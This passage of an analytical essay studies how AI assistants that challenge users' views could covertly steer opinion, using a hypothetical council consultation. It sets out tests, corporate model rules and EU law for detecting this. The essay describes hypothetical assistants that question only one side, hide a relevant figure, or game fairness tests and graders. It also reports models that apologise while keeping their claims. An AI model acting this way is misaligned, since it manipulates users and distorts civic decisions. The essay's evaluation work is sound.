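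Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, swap the topic instead of the user's opinion. They ask a model to praise or criticise opposing topics such as gun control and Second Amendment rights. Adding a caveat to one side is usually defensible in a single answer, so the bias shows only across many answers. They found that a model can look balanced without being fair, either by being equally cautious about everything or by adopting each user's slant.

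They therefore score evenness of tone and helpfulness separately. GPT-5.5 scored 76.3% for helpfulness but 38.0% for evenness of tone. Training a small model on both measures raised its tone score from 20.9% to 61.5% and its helpfulness score from 51.6% to 95.1%, so developers can reduce this kind of bias once they measure it.

An assistant could game a swap test for friction in much the same ways, by challenging nobody or asking everyone the same empty question. Automated graders may miss this. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes graded a pair as even-handed when one answer looked helpful and neutral but didn't engage with the request. Graders should check whether each challenge addresses something in the letter.

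A gap between the two sides can also have more than one cause. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) reports that models adjust their answers to suit whoever seems to be asking. Their answers moved several times further right for a conservative asker than left for a left-leaning one. So an assistant that doesn't favour the charge might still challenge its opponents more, because it adjusts its answers more for supporters. Adding a user who states no opinion would help to separate these causes. Either way, the council gets fewer opposing letters, but the developer would need to fix a different fault in each case.

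Tests that use longer conversations need someone to play the user, and AI models do this badly. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) found that real users pushed back mainly when the assistant disagreed with them, while a simulated user pushed back mainly when the assistant was wrong, even if the assistant was agreeing with the view it was supposed to hold. A simulated opponent of the charge might therefore drop a weak argument that Lena would defend, and the assistant would have less reason to keep pushing.

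This test can't detect when identical treatment affects the two sides differently. It can also produce a false positive if opponents' letters contain more mistakes, so the paired letters should contain equally serious mistakes.

### Disclosing the rule

If friction helps people reason, it should still help when they know the assistant's rule. An experiment could apply Breakey's sunlight test by showing one group the rule ("I ask opponents of the charge this question, but not supporters") before the conversation and withholding it from another group.

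*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested how disclosure affects open persuasion. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults each talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies on behalf of a campaign. People who saw no notice moved 12.6 points toward the policy on a 100-point scale. Those who saw a prominent label saying the content was AI-generated moved 13.1 points, although nearly all of them remembered the label. A third group also read the chatbot's instructions, including the one to conceal its goal, and moved 6.3 points.

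So a disclosure has to describe what the assistant is trying to do. About half the effect remained even with such a disclosure, which suggests that much of the chatbot's influence didn't depend on secrecy. The other half may have disappeared because people stopped being misled, or because they resented the campaign and discounted good arguments. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr couldn't tell which, since they asked about policies and not about claims with known answers. Combining disclosure with the split would show whether disclosure reduces the pull, the gain or both.

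Like the sunlight test, disclosure doesn't catch pressure that is applied openly. B could also pass, because its effect on ideal reasoners doesn't depend on secrecy. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that people may get used to a notice and that its accuracy depends on whoever runs the chatbot. A developer could write a notice that is true but uninformative, such as "I sometimes ask questions to help you think", so testers should write it themselves, based on what the swap test reveals.

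### Testing people later without the assistant

People can judge well with an assistant's help but no better than before, or even worse, without it. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed 67 people for a month as they judged whether news headlines and pictures were real. A chatbot talked them out of wrong answers and supported right ones, and their accuracy rose by 21% during these sessions. But when they judged new items alone, their accuracy was 15.3% lower in the fourth week than at the start. Measuring only the assisted sessions would have missed this decline. The study compared people with their own earlier scores, so fading interest may explain part of the decline.

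To test friction, researchers could return a week later with a different proposal, such as a parking scheme, and ask people to find the flaws in short arguments for and against it. They should count the flaws found on each side separately. Someone who has used B may have become better at criticising objections to traffic schemes but no better at criticising the case for them. Her total score would rise even though she had learned to doubt only one side.

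A developer could prepare users for the test by teaching them its vocabulary. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), people who received a full briefing on misleading strategies named one about three times as often when explaining why a claim was false. But the briefing didn't significantly improve the study's main measure, the average gap between participants' ratings of true and false claims. Scorers should therefore reward correct judgments and ignore technical terms. They should also count people who don't come back, since these may be the people who found the friction most annoying.

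An assistant could pass this test and still be steering its user. C could teach Lena to read a traffic survey but hide the shop figure from her.

### Showing people what was left out

A belief produced by hiding evidence is fragile, as Breakey argues, so researchers can test it by revealing the evidence. After Lena talks to C, they show her the fall in shop takings and the designers' explanation for it. She then rates her support for the charge again and says whether she accepts how C treated her.

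Any new fact might change a user's rating, so a second group should get the figure and the explanation from the start. Suppose C moves people's support from 30 to 50 out of 100, and it falls to 35 once they see the figure. If the second group also ends at 35, 15 of the 20 points depended on the omission. If C's users stay at 50 after seeing the figure while the second group ends at 35, hiding it may have had an effect that a later correction doesn't undo.

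With B, supporters never got the question, so researchers should ask them afterwards and see how many change their minds. Researchers should also tell opponents that supporters weren't asked.

The question about acceptance matters separately from the ratings because Lena might keep her new view and still object to what C did. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) proposes a similar standard, called reflective endorsement. An interaction meets this standard if people would approve of its whole course, judging by the preferences they end up with.

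But the assistant may have shaped those preferences. If C has taught Lena to care only about air quality, she may no longer mind that it hid a fact about shops. Kanwal and Tran also propose limiting how far and how fast an AI may shift someone's preferences compared with a baseline, which helps but doesn't remove the problem. Researchers could also describe C's method, without saying which side it favours, to residents who have never used C and so have no new opinion to defend, and ask whether they would accept the method.

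A developer would prefer to reveal something trivial or to add a persuasive excuse. To prevent that, supporters and opponents should each propose the facts and questions they think people needed. Some users will still reject a fair process, such as one that ignores a conspiracy theory they believe, so a low endorsement rate should be investigated but doesn't prove manipulation.

### Measuring the cost of saying no

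Employees enrolled in a pension by default can leave it, but Koralus notes that they must first give the paperwork their attention. Similarly, Lena may be free to ignore a challenge, but finding the way past it takes effort. Researchers can record how many seconds, clicks and typed words each side needs to decline, and how many people leave without a letter.

To find out why people leave, they could assign opponents of the charge to one of three versions of the assistant. One has no extra step, another requires an answer to B's question, and the third requires a dull task that takes as long, such as retyping part of a notice. Suppose each group has 1,000 opponents, and 950 finish their letter with no extra step, 900 with the dull task and 850 with the question. About 50 of the 100 lost letters would then be due to effort, and the other 50 to the question's content. Adding a one-click skip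 to the question would show how many people wanted to avoid it.

Measuring time and clicks misses some of what discourages people from skipping a challenge to their views. A button labelled "No, I'm not interested in other views" takes a second to press, but people may feel embarrassed to press it. A developer could also make the question easy to skip, then have the assistant write a worse letter for anyone who skips it, or ask again the next day. Testers should compare the letters written for people who skip with those written for people who don't, and follow people for more than one session.

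Koralus notes that a compulsory choice stops people from getting on with what they wanted to do. An assistant that asked "Would you like a challenge?" before every letter would add a step each time, so a setting that people choose once may be better. Even if people can easily decline a challenge, it may still be unfair to those who accept it.

### When there is no answer key

Nobody can calculate a truth-tracking gain for whether the charge is fair. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports that Anthropic acknowledged there is no agreed definition of political bias and no consensus on how to measure it.

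Researchers can solve part of the problem by separating facts from values. Lena's view depends on the daily fee, the likely fall in traffic, and who would pay, but also on how she weighs a nurse's commute against a child's asthma. Researchers can split the shift for the factual parts. Kanwal and Tran make a similar distinction in their rule that an AI shouldn't increase people's factual errors, which they explicitly don't extend to moral disagreement. But an assistant that only ever mentioned the asthma could still have steered someone who got every fact right.

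For the values, researchers can't change which side is true, so they would reverse the assistant's rule by building a version of B that questions only supporters. Let *u* be the shift toward supporting the charge with B, and *v* the shift in the same direction with the reversed version, both measured against an assistant without friction. Then (*u* − *v*)/2 is the part of the shift that comes from choosing whom to challenge, and (*u* + *v*)/2 is the part that doesn't depend on that choice.

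For example, if B raises support by 6 points and its mirror image lowers it by 2, the choice of whom to challenge accounts for 4 points in each direction. The remaining 2 points are a shift toward the charge that occurs in both cases. This may be because people who think harder about charges tend to like them, or because the model asks better questions on one side. Frantzi and colleagues suggest that positions in line with a model's training may get more coherent arguments regardless of their merit. Researchers could check this by replacing the model's questions with ones written by people from both camps.

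This method measures the effect of one-sidedness without anyone having to decide what is fair, but it can't show whether the shared 2 points are an improvement. The remaining tests don't need an answer key, although the later one works only if people agree on what counts as a flaw in an argument.

### Following beliefs turn by turn

Researchers can also track people's opinions during a conversation, which none of these tests does. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026), people talked to GPT-5, which argued against their initial view, and rated their agreement from 0 to 100 after each of its messages. The analyses cover 255 conversations, 84 of which the researchers sorted by how opinions changed. In those 84, about half of the people moved only 4 points on average. The others moved 44 points on average, with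 a large early jump and then a partial drift back.

Before-and-after ratings would miss that jump if people later returned to their original ratings, even though Lena might have sent her letter in the meantime. A trace also shows where to look for steering. If her opposition falls from 80 to 55 right after the question about quieter streets, the trace alone doesn't establish that the question caused the fall. To test that, researchers can remove the question for a random half of users and see whether the fall disappears.

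Moore and colleagues warn that repeatedly questioning people can change how they behave and may encourage them to keep their answers consistent. Researchers could measure this effect by repeatedly questioning only some participants and comparing them with the rest.

Their results also give another reason to test real people. They had an AI play someone who almost completely rejected the claim that governments should have the right to censor the internet. The persuader was supposed to keep the simulated person's belief in the claim low or lower it further. When the persuader only repeated that the claim was false, that belief rose from 3% to 92%. When it gave proper arguments, the belief hardly changed. A developer who tuned friction on such a simulation could learn very little about Lena.

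### One experiment that combines the tests

An experiment with 4,000 people could use all six tests. Each group of 1,000 would use one of four assistants: an ordinary one; Assistant A, which challenges everyone; Assistant B, which challenges only doubts about the charge; and a reversed version of B, which challenges only support for it.

1. Before recruiting anyone, researchers swap the opinions in several hundred letters and record whom each assistant challenges.
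2. Participants rate their support for a charge and their confidence in one factual claim about charges elsewhere. Every claim would favour the charge if it were true. A coin toss decides whether a person gets a true or a false one, and a pilot study has checked that both kinds are equally believable.
3. Participants ask their assistant for help with a letter that uses the claim. In the three friction groups, a random half read the assistant's rule first, and a separately chosen half can skip the challenge with one click. A quarter of all participants rate their confidence after every reply.
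4. Everyone gives both ratings again and decides whether to send the letter to a mock council.
5. A week later, they look for flaws in arguments about a parking scheme without any AI.
6. Finally, researchers show them what the other side was asked, collect new ratings, and ask whether they accept how the assistant treated them. They also correct every false claim.

For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect that exists, at the usual 5% significance threshold, each group needs about 15.7/*d*² people, where *d* is the effect in standard deviations. Detecting a shift of 0.36, the effect of the open conversation in Velez and colleagues' experiment, takes about 121 people per group, while detecting 0.034, the effect of their covert chatbot, takes about 13,600. The same numbers apply to pull and gain, since each uses everyone in the two groups being compared.

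With 1,000 people per group, the experiment could detect an effect of about 0.13. Within a friction group, comparing the 500 people who read the rule with the 500 who didn't could detect an effect of about 0.18. If researchers adjust for people's first ratings, and those ratings have a correlation of 0.8 with the final ones, they need only 36% as many people, or about 4,900 instead of 13,600.

Showing that A has no pull takes a different calculation, because a nonsignificant result may just mean that the study was too small. Researchers have to set a limit in advance and show that any pull is smaller than that. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did this for the AI label, ruling out any effect larger than 3.7 points, or 0.15 standard deviations. With the same limit and no adjustment for first ratings, a study with about 760 people per group would have an 80% chance of ruling out a larger pull if A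 really has none. Starting with 1,000 per group would leave enough people for the follow-up if up to about a quarter dropped out.

But an assistant with a pull of 0.034 would also pass under a limit of 0.15, and an effect that small could matter across a whole country. Ruling it out would take about 14,800 people per group before any adjustment. Few outside researchers could pay for a study that large, but a company with millions of users could run one as an ordinary product test.

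## Rules for assistants that challenge their users

AI developers publish rules for their models, the European Union bans some manipulative AI, and researchers have proposed principles for designing friction. Assistant A, which questions everyone, complies with most of these rules. Assistant B, which questions only opponents of the congestion charge, conflicts with the purpose of several. B is hard to catch because people mostly apply the rules to one conversation at a time.

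### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgment for situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that, under the new values, a model should be truthful about what it does as well as what it knows, and should strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

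The part of OpenAI's Model Spec closest to friction is a passage about requests that users may come to regret, which *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length. If someone is about to send an angry email, the model can point out consequences they have overlooked and help them reflect. But it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they might later decide "as a decision the user has already made". OpenAI warns that a model that privately decides what someone really wants risks "paternalism or worse". So a model may ask Lena what would change her mind, but it should write her letter if she still wants it.

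B can follow this guidance perfectly. It asks Lena a useful question, listens to her answer and writes the letter. If she asked whether B asks supporters the same question, it would have to answer truthfully, but few users would think to ask.

Two older rules fit B better. In announcing an earlier version of the Spec, OpenAI said that its models should avoid "steering users with an agenda". The red lines in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which cover every deployment of its models, rule out large-scale manipulation and eroding participation in civic processes. Mowshowitz reports that the 2026 update left the red lines unchanged. If B's maker wanted fewer opposing letters, B arguably crosses a red line, since writing to the council is participating in a civic process. Its maker would reply that one polite question doesn't erode participation.

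Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Spec have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. An example in which two users with opposite views make the same request would be more instructive. Even good examples would take time to have an effect. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters, OpenAI says its models don't yet fully reflect the updated Spec.

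Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on character and judgment than on fixed rules, but it is strict about honesty. Claude shouldn't create false impressions through selective framing or technically true statements, so Assistant C's silence about the fall in shop takings would not be allowed. Claude may influence people with evidence, sound arguments, and accurate and relevant appeals to emotion or self-interest, but not by exploiting psychological weaknesses. Anthropic adds a rule of thumb similar to Breakey's sunlight test: if Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong.

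B fails this test if we apply it to the rule for choosing whom to question. But a model talking with Lena would probably apply it to the question itself, which it would have no reason to hide. If B's pattern is an accident of training, the model may not even detect that it wouldn't have questioned a supporter.

For requests that might be harmful, Anthropic's constitution suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the response that would be the best policy for all of them. A model could do something similar before challenging a user, by checking whether it would put the same question to someone with the opposite opinion who had written an equally good letter. This takes almost no extra work, but it only works if the model predicts its own behaviour correctly, so developers would still need to swap the opinions and compare the results.

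Anthropic also wants Claude to be even-handed on contested political questions, without pretending that the evidence is balanced when it isn't. Companies that build products on Claude can change some of its defaults, but they can't have it manipulate users against their own interests. This limit might not rule out B, because B's question may well serve Lena's interests. It harms the residents who wanted an accurate consultation.

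### What European law bans

The European Union's AI Act has prohibited certain practices since 2 February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) bans selling, deploying or using an AI system when all of these conditions hold:

1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. The aim or the effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
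3. This causes them to take a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A separate clause bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, again only where significant harm is likely.

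Well-meant friction rarely meets the second condition, because a good question makes people better able to reach an informed decision. It rarely meets the fourth either. In its 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices, the European Commission counts physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and considers how severe, widespread and reversible it is. A minute's delay or an annoying question is far too minor to qualify. The guidelines also exempt a hypothetical chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking. Quitting may be stressful, but the Commission considers the discomfort temporary and outweighed by the health benefit. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's courts could interpret the Act differently.

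Friction's mild effect protects it here more than its designer's good intentions do. Condition 2 covers effects as well as aims, so a company can't excuse itself by saying that it only meant to encourage reflection. For example, a health assistant might hide relevant facts and repeatedly make diabetic patients doubt that they need insulin. If some of them stopped taking it, all four conditions could be met.

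B would almost certainly fall outside the ban. Some opponents make a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and a regulator could argue that hiding the rule is deceptive. But the question helps Lena think, so it is hard to argue that B impairs her ability to decide. It would be easier to argue that B impairs the council's ability, because the council relies on a misleading count of letters. Even then, the regulator would have to show that significant harm was likely, and trace it to the missing letters rather than to the many other influences on the council's vote.

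If the town held a referendum on the charge and B's maker intended B to influence the result, the Act would class B as a high-risk system. The maker would then have duties such as managing risks and providing for human oversight, but could still offer B.

### Consent, context and framing

Designers could adopt stricter rules than the law requires. In *Antagonistic AI*, Cai, Arawjo and Glassman (2024) consider a much harsher kind of friction than A's question. They ask whether AI systems that are confrontational, dismissive or rude might sometimes help people examine their assumptions or become more resilient. Their evidence comes from a design workshop with 17 participants and from trying out such systems themselves. One system, "Debbie Downer", harshly criticised every idea it received, and one researcher found it useful for brainstorming and kept using it. But one researcher also received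 a reply from the model Llama 2 that giving up smoking was a stupid idea.

Cai and colleagues propose three requirements for assistants that challenge their users. Users must opt in (consent). The system should consider when and where it challenges someone, perhaps after checking their mood (context). It should also place the challenge within a story, a rationale or a hypothetical situation (framing). Cai and colleagues suspect that antagonism helps users only if users remain in control of it.

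A would need a setting that lets users turn on criticism in order to meet the first requirement. But B could have the same setting and, among the users who turn it on, question only the opponents. Users who consent to criticism therefore can't tell from the setting whether everyone gets the same criticism.

Framing does more to address one-sidedness. If Lena asks the assistant to play a councillor who supports the charge, she knows its objections will favour the charge and can discount them accordingly. An assistant that presents itself as a neutral editor gives her no such warning.

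### Friction in proportion to risk

Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, propose "calibrated friction", which increases with the risk of relying on the AI's output. An assistant should let people move quickly when the evidence is strong and little is at stake, and slow them down when the evidence is thin or conflicting, or when a mistake would matter. To slow them down, it might mark an uncertain claim, point out that its sources conflict, or ask for confirmation before an important step.

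The risk is hard to measure. Karnatak and colleagues advise against relying on the model's stated confidence, because it tends to be high whether or not the model is right. They prefer signs such as the quality of the retrieved sources and how far those sources agree. Friction can also backfire if it directs people to a misleading sign. If Lena is already studying a citation that doesn't support the claim, telling her to look at it again may only reassure her.

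They also describe how users learn less from friction when there is too much of it. AVA-AI, an assistant for development professionals, initially drew on about 50 reports and declined to answer 40 to 70% of the time. Users concluded that it wasn't very capable. Once it had over 4,000 reports, it declined less than 10% of the time, and users began to take a refusal to mean that the evidence was lacking. Likewise, if an assistant asks Lena "Are you sure?" after every sentence, she can't use the question to work out which sentence is wrong.

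Under this proposal, neither A nor B has a good reason for its question, because neither checks whether anything in the letter is doubtful. A asks everyone, and B asks people because of their opinion. Both could meet the proposal's standard if they questioned doubtful claims instead, such as an unsourced figure for shop closures.

The proposal also requires an assistant to give people equal credibility whoever they seem to be, which bears on B. Karnatak and colleagues discuss a test in which five models gave more complete guidance when the same clinical cases came from a physician rather than a patient. A reviewer who saw only a patient's conversation might have mistaken the less complete guidance for caution. In the wider benchmark, an AI judge found no harm from withheld help in 73% of the responses that a physician had rated as harmful.

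So far, calibrated friction is a principle with no scoring method and no trial to support it. It also works best for claims that sources can support. An assistant can't use the level of agreement among sources to decide how much to question Lena's belief that the charge is unfair.

### Keeping factual errors from growing

In their proposal for "constructive alignment", Kanwal and Tran start from the idea that AI systems inevitably shape what people want, so designers should limit how they do it. One of their limits is the rule against increasing people's factual errors. If *b* is a factual belief behind someone's preferences and *E*(*b*) is its error, then the expected error after each step of an interaction must be no greater than the error before it:

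expected *E*(*b* after) ≤ *E*(*b* before)

For forecasts, they suggest measuring error with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability someone gives an event and the outcome (1 if it happens, 0 if it doesn't). If Lena gives a 30% chance that the charge will cut traffic, and it does, her error is (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49. If an assistant shows her good traffic data and she moves to 60%, her error falls to 0.16.

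B passes this test, which is a serious weakness in the test. The ideal Bayesian whose first report went against the charge has a credence of 0.30 that the charge cuts traffic, so her expected error is 0.21. After B sends her to a second report, it falls to about 0.18. B leaves supporters alone, so their error stays the same. Nobody's expected error grows, yet the council gets fewer opposing letters. The rule protects the accuracy of each person's beliefs, but it allows B to improve only one side's.

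The rule can also be too strict. Suppose someone is 70% sure of a true claim, and a fair objection lowers this to 60% until they hear the reply. Their error rises from 0.09 to 0.16. If applied at every step, the rule could forbid an assistant from playing devil's advocate against a true belief, even if the person would understand the belief better afterwards. Measuring the error only at the end of the conversation would avoid this.

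Kanwal and Tran also argue that requirements should become stricter as a system's influence grows. That would help with B if most of the town used it.

The table compares the verdicts. Calibrated friction is the only rule that B could be found to break from Lena's conversation alone, and A would be breaking it in the same way.

| Rule | Assistant A | Assistant B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Acceptable if it writes the letter when the user declines to answer | Arguably crosses a red line if its maker wanted fewer opposing letters |
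| Anthropic's constitution | Acceptable | Fails if its maker wouldn't disclose whom it questions |
| AI Act, Article 5 | Legal | Almost certainly legal |
| Antagonistic AI | Must let users opt in | Could pass by letting opponents opt in |
| Calibrated friction | Fails, because it ignores whether the letter is doubtful | Fails for the same reason |
| Constructive alignment's limit on factual error | Passes if its questions don't mislead | Passes |

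### How much friction is enough

None of these rules specifies how much friction is best. Marchal and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, raise the question but leave it open. Some users resent an AI that makes them work harder, while others want one that does.

They suggest a "marketplace of epistemic models", in which people choose an assistant according to how it treats their thinking. They say this would require clear labels, standards that outsiders can audit, and independent tests. A label could then show how often an assistant challenges people, and a tester could report whether it challenges both sides equally. They would also keep minimum safeguards that no user can switch off, such as refusing to produce content that incites violence. Beyond these, the assistant would add context by default and leave the user in control.

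There may be no single best amount. A delay that helps someone decide whether to sell a house would be absurd for someone choosing a font. Even if researchers found the ideal number of questions for a letter about a congestion charge, B could ask each opponent exactly that number.

### When the user pushes back

Users often argue when an assistant challenges them, and the assistant then has to decide whether to persist. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (September 2026), Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues asked 14 models questions about subjects such as health, law and politics, then had a scripted user object to the answers. The objections ranged from "I don't think that's quite right" to "That's completely false", and contained no new evidence. An AI judge labelled the 32,340 replies.

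The models validated the user in 85% of replies, for example by apologising or praising the objection, but kept their original claim in 65%. They abandoned the claim in 15% and replaced it with another in 1.5%. About a third of replies contained an explicit apology, and in 59% of those the model kept its claim. Someone who reads "You're right, I apologise" could easily think the model has corrected itself when it hasn't.

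Models also differed widely in how often they abandoned their claims. GPT-5.2 did so in 0.8% of replies, and a small DeepSeek model in 40%. About 96% of first answers to purely factual questions were correct, so a model that backed down on these questions was usually giving up a correct answer. When users objected to advice, the models often referred them to someone else, in 57% of replies about health and 49% about law.

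Alnasser and colleagues describe what models do and don't judge which replies were appropriate. They tested objections to answers, while Lena may be objecting to the friction itself. An assistant should treat these two kinds of objection differently.

If the assistant says a fee is £5, as the council's website does, and Lena says it is £50, the assistant should keep its answer, show her the page, and not apologise as if it had been wrong. If she produces a newer notice with a different figure, it should change its answer and explain why, but her annoyance alone isn't evidence either way.

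If she says "I've thought about it, just write the letter", she is making a decision about her own time and her own views, so the assistant has nothing to defend. It should write the letter as well as it otherwise would, and not repeat its question in different words. A model that apologises without giving up its claim might likewise apologise for pressing her and then ask about quieter streets.

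However, if the letter still contains the wrong fee, the assistant can mention the fee once more when it delivers the draft, because she may have declined the discussion without meaning to send an error. After that, she is free to send the letter as it is.

Developers should also check whether an assistant is equally persistent with both sides. An assistant could ask everyone the same opening question, then drop the matter when supporters object but continue when opponents do. A test that covered only the first exchange would miss this difference.

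### Optional or compulsory

All of this assumes that people can decline to be challenged. The strongest argument against letting them decline is Ahlstrom-Vij's, that people who overrate their own reasoning won't choose help with it. In Tennessee, most students who had an AI tutor on their screens rarely used it, and adults trying to finish a letter may be no more willing to accept help.

The loss could be large. For example, 1,000 people might each write a letter to the council, with 200 of them turning on a mode that checks their facts. If those 200 are careful people, perhaps only 5% of their letters contain a serious error, compared with 20% of the letters from the other 800. That makes 170 errors in total. If checking a letter removes half of such errors, the optional mode would remove 5 of them, while a compulsory one would remove 85.

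But compulsory friction gives its designer influence over all the assistant's users, including on questions a town is still debating, even when the designer treats both sides alike. Suppose 600 opponents and 400 supporters would write to the council, but everyone must now answer A's question first. If supporters have a ready answer from the council's leaflet, perhaps 5% of them give up, compared with 15% of opponents. The council then gets 510 letters against the charge and 380 in favour, so the opponents' share falls from 60% to 57%. The developer may not have wanted this, but the town's residents didn't vote for it and couldn't avoid it.

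OpenAI writes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it doesn't want control of AI concentrated among a few. A company that took this seriously would hesitate to decide which doubts millions of people must consider before they can write to their representatives. Competition would help only if people could easily switch assistants and rival assistants didn't all ask the same questions.

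Both arguments are sound, but they apply most strongly to different kinds of belief. The case for reaching everyone is strongest for errors that people can check, such as the wrong fee. An assistant can point out the error to every user, cite a source, and still let them continue. This gives the developer little power, because anyone can check the source. The danger of controlling opinion is greatest for questions about fairness and priorities, where nobody can use a source to correct the developer. Challenges to those views should be optional, even though many people who could benefit from them will never turn them on.

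A default can reach some of those people. The assistant could show a question about the user's views beside a finished draft, where the user could read it in a few seconds or ignore it. More people would see the question than would search for a setting, but the developer would still choose what most of them see. It would be safer to take the questions from a list that both sides helped write, and to publish how often each side sees them.

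Schools and employers can reasonably require more. A teacher may insist that students answer an objection before submitting an essay, because they have joined a course to learn how to argue and can complain to someone if the objections are one-sided, whereas Lena hasn't joined anything like that. The case against compulsory questions would be even stronger if the council itself provided the assistant for its consultation, because the council proposed the charge and would be deciding what its critics had to think about before they could object.
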